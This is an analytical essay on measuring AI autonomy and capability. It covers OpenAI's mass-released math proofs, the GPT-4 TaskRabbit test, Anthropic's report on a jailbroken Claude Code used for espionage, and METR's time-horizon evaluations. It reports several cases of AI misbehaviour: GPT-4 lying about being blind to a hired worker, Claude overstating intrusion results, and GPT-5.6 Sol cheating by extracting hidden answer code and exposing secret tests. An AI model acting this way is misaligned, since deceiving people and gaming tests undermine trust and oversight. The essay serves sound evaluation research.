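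This was a good disclosure, and it shows how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from the human's. Telling a model to return to a promising strategy adds no new mathematics, but recognising which strategy is promising takes mathematical skill. Five out of ten is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many problems the model could solve with an attentive expert's help. Without that help, it would presumably have solved five or fewer.

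For the second batch, the organisers themselves tested the systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers four: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built by academic teams, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. Expert referees graded the proofs. Since the developers could not rewrite a prompt after seeing the problems, this came much closer to testing whether the systems could prove results unaided.

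*ProofCouncil* (2026), by the ETH Zurich and Aarhus team, reports that the referees judged its scaffold's proofs of six problems correct or in need of only minor revisions, at about $350 per problem. A single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems that the team analysed. The scaffold therefore cost 29 times as much for two more solutions, and a difference of two in nine could easily be luck. Spending the same money on 29 separate queries per problem might have produced more correct proofs, but a person or a program would have had to pick them out, which is part of what a scaffold like ProofCouncil is for.

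### From ten proofs to 372

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten proofs on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each proof had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Later that month, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. Calegari did not know how well placed his source was.

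The missing number makes a large difference to the cost. If each attempt costs c and a share p of them succeed, the average cost of a success is

c / p.

A solution would cost at most $2,000 if ten out of ten attempts succeeded, but up to $100,000 if ten out of 500 did, assuming that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

OpenAI began training a stronger model on August 28, which soon solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI used 10,000 agents and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), spent millions of dollars on computing. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems by September 21.

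That advisory group, AGMAI, consists of nine mathematicians. OpenAI helped form it after an open letter criticised how AI companies were treating mathematics. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that its members are unpaid and independent of OpenAI, and that the Institute for Advanced Study supports them. The group gathered more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on September 29. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish their prompts, costs and failures, among other things. It also asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, but OpenAI declined.

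A week later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compiles much of what is known about how OpenAI got them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues contrast the rate of 372 in 4,000, about 9%, with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates probably come from quite different sets of problems, which is why it matters how the problems were chosen.

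The table compares AGMAI's main requests with the October release.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Only the description "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
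| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% by October 10 |
| The number of comparable problems that failed | About 4,000 problems attempted in total |
| How it chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents these details as a step towards openness, and they are a clear improvement on August. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about the same, including them raises the cost to around $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. This is still very cheap for progress on a problem that specialists had left open.

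### One prompt, one agent

OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If so, nobody steered the model during those runs, which rules out much of the help that OpenAI had disclosed for First Proof. The low average computing cost fits this description, since a swarm of agents like the one used on Navier–Stokes would have cost far more.

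But a single prompt might contain one sentence stating the problem, or ten pages that survey failed approaches and suggest which one to revive. The description also covers only the run that succeeded, so it would still be accurate if someone had tried three other wordings first. Readers can check the prompts for the ten results that OpenAI documented, but those may not be typical, because OpenAI chose them.

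The exceptions to the standard procedure include one of the most important results, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, when nobody had previously been able to exclude any strip of fixed width. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it needed much more computing, though it could also mean that people were more involved.

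Lean confirms that the derivation proves the formal statement, so people only have to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Several of Aletheia's 50 beside-the-point answers could have passed a Lean check if somebody had copied the loose wording into the formal statement. Checking this match is easy for the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library. Nobody had done this systematically for the other results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

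### The Unique Games proof

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can, which means that almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the approximations that standard methods give is NP-hard.

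Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for many years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and asked GPT-6 Astra to assemble the key claims from different parts of it. She described its central construction as "a completely new bizarre code" and still suspected that a more natural proof existed. By October 30 she had given a talk on the proof (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*).

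Her reaction is some evidence that no expert steered the model, because a steered proof would more likely have followed a route that experts favoured and been easier to read. Lenat's surprise at AM's discoveries was evidence of the same kind, but hers is stronger because she had no part in building the system. Her reaction doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or what the prompt contained, and the Lean certificate can't either.

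Crediting earlier mathematicians is a separate difficulty. Moshkovitz complained that many of the citations were irrelevant or confusing, and that the paper invoked earlier work without explaining why it applied. AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them even when a model had found the ideas independently. This request makes sense after the Erdős episode, since a model trained on most of the published literature may reuse someone's idea without naming its source.

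### Two proofs on the same day

The November results came from more than one company. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis to a family of similar functions. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Alpöge had "gotten Anthropic models to" prove it, which could mean one prompt or weeks of guidance.

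On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. A small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that no such circuit can compute the permanent. For an n × n grid, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit size as

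exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) for Anthropic and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI,

where Ω means "at least a constant times". Both grow faster than any power of n, which is what the conjecture requires, and Anthropic's bound is the stronger of the two.

The different bounds suggest that the companies had different proofs. Because two systems solved the same famous problem at nearly the same time, it is much less likely that either success depended on one gifted person's prompts. This is weaker evidence of how often such systems succeed, because both companies could choose which problem to work on and when to announce a result.

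### Whether the details still matter

Some people will reasonably find these questions pedantic by now. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each achievement and promise to be impressed by the next one. His complaint supports the view that once a model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, nobody needs to see its prompt to know that AI can do important mathematics. He doesn't say that disclosure is unimportant, though, and he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

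That is right as a ceiling claim. The model could do this with the preparation OpenAI gave it, and no later disclosure about prompts or failures will change that. Even if a person had contributed a large hint to each of the 372 results, the model's share would still far exceed anything an AI system could have done two years earlier.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) claims that AI tools will accomplish some research tasks "at some expense", with "some level of human supervision" and at some success rate. Forecasts of autonomous research need all three specified. The October release documents the expense fairly well and the success rate partly, but readers must mostly take OpenAI's word for the level of supervision. A success rate also means little without knowing how people chose the problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample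 of mathematicians' published conjectures, so that neither the developers nor the testers can favour promising ones.

All of these problems also came from people. *First Proof* describes its questions as belonging to the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has found the question and the framework for it. An autonomous research agent would also have to choose its questions, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly even when someone else had chosen the question.

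The success rate matters even more outside mathematics. A model that solves 6% of problems is very useful if Lean can pick out the correct proofs, because the failures waste only computing time. In a field with no such checker, somebody has to read all the answers, as the mathematicians did for Aletheia and as Sakana AI's team did when it chose which AI-written papers to submit. A forecaster who knows only the successes can't tell how much reading people would still have to do.

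## Two reports of dangerous autonomy: the worker hired for GPT-4 and the espionage campaign of 2025

Exaggerating how independently a model worked mainly misplaces credit when the result is a theorem, but it distorts estimates of risk when the ability is dangerous. Two well-known reports of this kind concern GPT-4 lying to a hired worker in 2023 and a hacking campaign in 2025. OpenAI's account of the lie left out most of what people had done. Anthropic disclosed the human role in the hacking campaign but summarized it as a percentage that is hard to interpret.

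### What the researchers did for GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, describes one example in five short points. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the answer.

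The evaluators later published a transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening an account requires solving a CAPTCHA, so the model's task was to hire a human to open the account. The evaluators supplied a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The plan to hire somebody, the choice of website and the human identity therefore came from people.

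The model had no working browser either. It wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out by hand and typed back what the page showed. The evaluators described the researcher as "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

Within this set-up, the model itself wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and sent the details for the new account. When the worker reported that the account was ready, the model tried to log in to check and met another CAPTCHA. Its next step was to pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted this step and wrote in its place: "I cannot solve Captchas. However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." The model continued from this text and asked the worker for help.

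The worker solved that puzzle, but the site then displayed one more. The model returned to the chat, where the worker had asked, with a laughing reaction, whether it was a robot. The model replied with a lie it wrote itself. Nothing in the published part of the prompt suggests the lie, although the evaluators withheld the opening instructions. The worker solved the last puzzle as well. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher then ended the run, so the model never logged in.

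*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, by the newsletter writer thinkingaides, points out that the worker had opened the account, which was all the prompt asked for, before the question about robots came up. It argues that a fair researcher would have stopped when the model got stuck. Without the researcher's two sentences, the run would probably have stalled and the lie would not have happened. But helping the model was also a fair choice. The evaluators wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, so they helped with obstacles that seemed trivial. This is a reasonable way to find out what a slightly better model might do, as long as the help is reported next to the result. In later tests, the evaluators no longer helped agents that got stuck.

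### How the story spread

The first retellings relied on OpenAI's five points. Cox, a journalist at Vice, quoted them in his report on the experiment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* describes GPT-4 as "posing as a visually impaired person" and contacting the worker, and its short description doesn't mention the researcher at the keyboard.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the story to a much larger audience, on television and in the New York Times. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, Harari (2024) writes that GPT-4 could not solve the puzzles by itself, "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit" and duped a worker into helping. He concludes that the model has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning it can work out how things look to another person and use this to manipulate them.

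Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares Harari's version with the transcript and calls it "wildly misleading", while noting that it is nearly identical to OpenAI's. That is a roughly fair division of blame. Harari could hardly have learned about the debit card or the rewritten step from the system card, but he could have known that the model did not think of TaskRabbit by itself, because OpenAI lists hiring people through such services among the tasks that the evaluators set. OpenAI also reports that the versions of GPT-4 in this test, which produced the most famous example of the model's autonomy, were "ineffective" at replicating autonomously.

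The lie may also have achieved little. The worker had opened the account and solved another puzzle before asking whether the model was a robot. At most, the lie secured one more answer, which arrived too late to use. The transcript doesn't show whether the worker believed the lie.

The human role is easy to misreport. Quanta Magazine corrected its description of that role four days after publication, and the corrected essay still attributes the help to OpenAI's researchers, although it came from the Alignment Research Center.

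The essay also plays down the lie itself, arguing that language models produce statistically likely text and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA. This may well explain where the excuse came from, but a likely excuse can fool a person just as easily as an original one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, is more careful. She thinks people overestimate these systems, and she rejects the old argument that a system with a goal will naturally start to seek power and protect itself. But she adds that a system with access to someone's money could do catastrophic harm even if it is only playing a role. The TaskRabbit run fits her view quite well, since it is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person when this helped with its task, but poor evidence that it could have devised or carried out the scheme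 alone.

### The espionage campaign

The second case was a real crime. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. A blog post with the same title adds that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

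People chose the targets and built the scaffold that ran many copies of Claude, connected them to common security tools, tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. They had to get past Claude's safeguards before it would take part. During an operation, they approved the move from examining a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the searching, testing, sorting and record-keeping in between.

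The full report gives the figure as a share of tactical work, but the blog post gives it as "80-90% of the campaign". Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, uses only the top of the range. Dropping the word "tactical" changes the meaning, because people chose the targets every time, and that choice is not tactical work.

### What a percentage of autonomy can count

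Any such percentage requires a list of steps and a decision about how much each step counts. If the operation has n steps, the AI's share is

share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where aᵢ is 1 if the AI did step i and 0 if a person did, and wᵢ is the weight of that step. Giving every step a weight of 1 counts actions. Using minutes as weights counts time. To count decisions, the analyst gives a weight of 1 to steps where a different choice would have changed the outcome, and 0 to the rest. To count skill, the analyst gives more weight to the steps that need more expertise.

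Suppose a group uses an agent to steal a company's plans for a new product. The agent performed 380 of the 400 logged actions. It worked for twelve hours and its operators for one. Ten decisions determined the outcome. People made seven of them: which company to attack, what to look for, whether to go on at each of four stages, and what to keep. The agent made the other three: where to look first, when to abandon a dead end, and which documents seemed important. The agent also did three of the five steps that were too hard for a beginner. The group had spent 60 hours beforehand building its framework.

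| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| Working time | 12 hours | 1 hour | 92% |
| Steps that need an expert | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Decisions that settle the outcome | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Working time with preparation | 12 hours | 61 hours | 16% |

All five percentages correctly describe the same operation, but some are easy to change. If the logging software recorded each of the agent's actions as ten smaller ones, the agent's share of actions would rise from 95% to 99.5%, even though nobody had done anything differently. If the group reused its framework against 30 companies, preparation would come to only two hours per operation, and the 16% in the bottom row would become 80%.

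Which measure to use depends on the question. The operators' time is the relevant measure for how many attacks a small group can run, and the skill measure is relevant to whether beginners could do the same. Whether the AI would have attacked anyone without human direction is a question about decisions, and the 95% in this example would be a very misleading answer to it.

### What Anthropic's figure might measure

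Anthropic's figure doesn't clearly match any of these measures. In one of Anthropic's two examples of how the work was divided, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%. Its share of the actions must have been even higher, since Claude made thousands of requests at the peak and people made only a few critical decisions. Its share of the decisions can't be calculated, because Anthropic doesn't say how many important choices Claude made.

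Anthropic says it based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. That is more support than Lenat gave for his 60/40 division of credit, but Anthropic publishes no counts or formula that would let anyone repeat the calculation.

The speed of the attack doesn't show who decided what to do, although Anthropic writes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests per second do show that no person was typing each one, but an ordinary script can work at that speed too. (The blog post first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.) The framework also contained ordinary code that tracked the state of the attack and managed its phases, so a program that people wrote may have done some of what looks like the AI's work.

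A more serious problem is that Anthropic can see only what happens inside Claude, a limit it acknowledges, though not in connection with the percentage. If the hackers planned their operations, checked results or did some of the work by hand on their own machines, Anthropic's records would not show it, and the estimate of the human share would be too low. At least some of this probably happened. Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so according to Anthropic the hackers had to validate all claimed results carefully. This could easily take longer than the few minutes in the two examples.

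The hours and minutes are still more informative than the percentage. On those figures, an operator who only reviewed Claude's work could keep roughly twenty such jobs going at once. That would let a small team do much more, even if people made every critical decision.

### The doubts and the reply

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some outside security specialists were not persuaded. One complaint in the readers' comments on *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, was that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders would need to look for the same attack on their own networks. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive traces to publish. Having few traces would not have prevented Anthropic from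 publishing a count of actions and approvals, with the victims' details removed.

Anthropic also sells Claude, and Quanta Magazine's essay argues that frightening stories are excellent advertising for AI companies. This is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but a weak reason to think Anthropic invented the campaign. Its account discusses how Claude made up results, which an advertisement would probably leave out.

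Anthropic's best defence is that it disclosed the facts its critics use. The full report's summary states that human operators selected the targets and that Claude sometimes fabricated data, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The main text describes the operators' approvals and their 10 to 20% share of the effort. Readers could easily learn what the hackers had contributed, whereas readers of OpenAI's five points could not discover the researcher's part in the TaskRabbit run. The remaining complaint is about how human involvement is measured. The blog post's phrase "without substantial human intervention" is defensible if it refers to time or actions, but not if it refers to decisions.

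### Whether the reports of 2026 do better

Anthropic has since published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It concludes that the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers "is no longer technical skill but orchestration". These accounts are a much better basis for claims about attackers in general than one striking campaign, though they include only people whom Anthropic caught.

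The finding also makes the 80 to 90% figure look less important. That figure measures the AI's share of tactical work, which leaves out most of the framework that people built in 2025. If orchestration separates the dangerous attackers from the rest, that framework may have mattered more than the percentage suggests.

In September 2026, Anthropic followed with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which presents case studies from seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. According to CyberScoop (2026), the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. CyberScoop also quotes Anthropic's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but some of the most notable examples. Cases chosen for being notable can show what is possible, but their average share of autonomy would be a poor estimate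 of the average across all misuse.

The 2026 reports are therefore better evidence of who can now mount an attack than of how people and AI divide the work. More cases of the same kind would not fix this, because an AI company's records leave out whatever the attackers did elsewhere. A sound figure for the division of work would also need evidence from the human side, such as the attackers' computers after an arrest, or a controlled exercise in which researchers log every minute the operators spend.

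## How much preparation a test of dangerous ability should allow: METR's time horizons

Many readers of the TaskRabbit story concluded that GPT-4 was more independent than it was. People who test models for dangerous abilities have more reason to fear underestimating a model. Safety tests usually support ceiling claims, and a determined user might spend months on prompts and tools. If testers spend only an afternoon on them and the model fails, they may report that an ability is absent when they did too little to bring it out. Researchers call the work of bringing out an ability elicitation, and doing too little of it under-elicitation.

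Hidden adaptation still makes comparisons between models unreliable in these tests. If testers spend three weeks preparing one model and a day preparing another, the difference between the scores partly reflects the unequal preparation.

Both problems affect the time horizon, a widely cited measure of how difficult a task AI agents can complete. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4.

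### From human hours to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

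The team first collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Next, each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

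p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon, and β a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the odds fall by a factor of 16 as task length rises by a factor of 16. β is therefore 1. The odds are even at two hours, which is the agent's horizon.

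The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). This agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2 × 1/4 hours, or 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019.

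### The estimates of 2026

The estimates have since grown much longer and much less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

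Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the best models now complete most of it. If the example agent improves until it completes half of the eight-hour tasks, and still completes 80% of the half-hour ones, its horizon rises to eight hours. If it instead completes 70% of the eight-hour tasks, the curve becomes so flat that it reaches 50% only at about 625 hours, although the longest tasks the agent was tested on take eight hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

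The intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because the errors are largely shared. For example, a test that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

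The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

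### Which failures testers may fix

All of these figures depend on how METR prepares each model. METR first runs a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and makes "any tweaks needed to address spurious failures". It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. Keeping the two sets separate avoids the office builders' mistake, as long as the tweaks don't depend on the test tasks.

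In 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities that divided failures into three kinds. A failure is "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and one simple fix would work on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The third kind is a tradeoff, where an easy fix for one set of tasks could hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

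Testers were to work on all three kinds using the development tasks. In the final test, they had to leave the remaining real failures alone but fix every spurious one, if necessary by repairing the run by hand or counting it as a success. They could treat tradeoffs either way.

Changing results on the test set is reasonable for a ceiling claim, although it would normally be a serious fault. A criminal who saw the model's instructions cut off would repair the scaffold and try again. METR's distinction between spurious and real failures also sorts the office builders' changes fairly well. Stopping at the first error message would hurt an agent on almost any task, so correcting that fixes a spurious failure. A hint about which three folders to search is specific to the task, and METR classed the lack of such hints as a real failure.

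Testers decide what kind of failure occurred after they have seen it, which gives them discretion. The researcher who rewrote GPT-4's step in the TaskRabbit run had to make a similar judgement. METR tried to limit this discretion by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the problem, and whether it recurred in the same direction. It also suggested that a third party read the transcripts of failed runs. METR treats a large fall in the score after testers exclude or repeat runs as a warning sign, because they may be gaming the test to make the model look weak, which a developer hoping to release it might prefer.

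METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under these guidelines and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The guidelines said an evaluation should account for abilities that a moderate amount of further work, including extra training, would probably bring out in the model, because users can try many prompts and a thief could retrain a stolen model.

### Whether a better scaffold lengthens the horizon

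METR has mostly used two scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Critics reasonably wondered whether commercial coding scaffolds, which companies have spent years improving for their own models, would do much better.

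METR (2026) tested this in February by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then comparing the results with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To account for luck in the choice of tasks and runs, METR randomly resampled the results thousands of times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

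The researcher had looked for technical faults in runs where the commercial scaffolds did much worse than METR's, and had corrected the scores when the grading program rejected a right answer over a stray space or line break. This one-sided check favoured the commercial scaffolds, which makes their failure to outperform METR's more convincing. One likely reason for that failure is that companies design these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

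Models read and write text in small units called tokens. The test had allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million also barely changed its horizon.

These results support METR's choice of scaffolds for two 2025 models, but "no huge difference" could still mean a fairly large one. The researcher doubted, for instance, that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would more than double the horizon, but a doubling is about seven months of progress at the long-run rate.

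METR also doesn't give every model the same scaffold. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and METR used the better one for each. That is right for a claim about the most a model can do, but it means that comparing the two horizons compares the models together with their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that the team behind the original horizons spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the rest. The team treated its figures as reasonable lower bounds.

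### Runs that cheat

By mid-2026, scoring runs had become a larger source of uncertainty than the scaffold. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it.

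METR counts cheating runs as failures, which gives the estimate of 11.3 hours. METR (2026) reports that counting them as successes raises the estimate beyond 270 hours. Tabbit (2026), a website that summarises AI test results, lists a third treatment that gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours would take more than two and a half years at the long-run rate of progress, but here it comes entirely from how the same runs are scored. The gap was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the cheating runs included, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

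For a claim about software skill, 11.3 hours is the better figure, but it is probably too low, because a model that took a shortcut on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The 270 hours is mostly an artefact of the flat curve in the example above. The cheating runs still matter for safety testing, because finding and exploiting a fault in a test environment is itself a skill that could be dangerous, though a time horizon is a poor way to measure it.

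METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two careful teams could therefore get quite different horizons from the same model, even with the same scoring rule. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test.

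### Three scaffolds on one set of questions

METR compared two models in two scaffolds each. Starace ran a larger comparison on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. He registered his plan in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds. The first was the ordinary ReAct loop. In the second, a planner divided up the work, an actor carried it out and a rater reviewed it. In the third, the model had to write a complete plan before it could use any tools. Each model tried 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones three times in each scaffold.

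Starace's headline result is that the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. This figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. In the main analysis, which counts those attempts as wrong, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two structured scaffolds, so 14 is probably too small. But 28 may be too large, since the fault could have occurred more often on long, difficult attempts, and leaving those out would make the structured scaffolds look better than they are.

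The other gaps on the harder questions, in the main analysis, were 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace calls the GPT-5.5 result borderline because its interval only just excludes zero. Even that is generous, because the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest. It can never be negative, so chance alone will nearly always produce a gap above zero.

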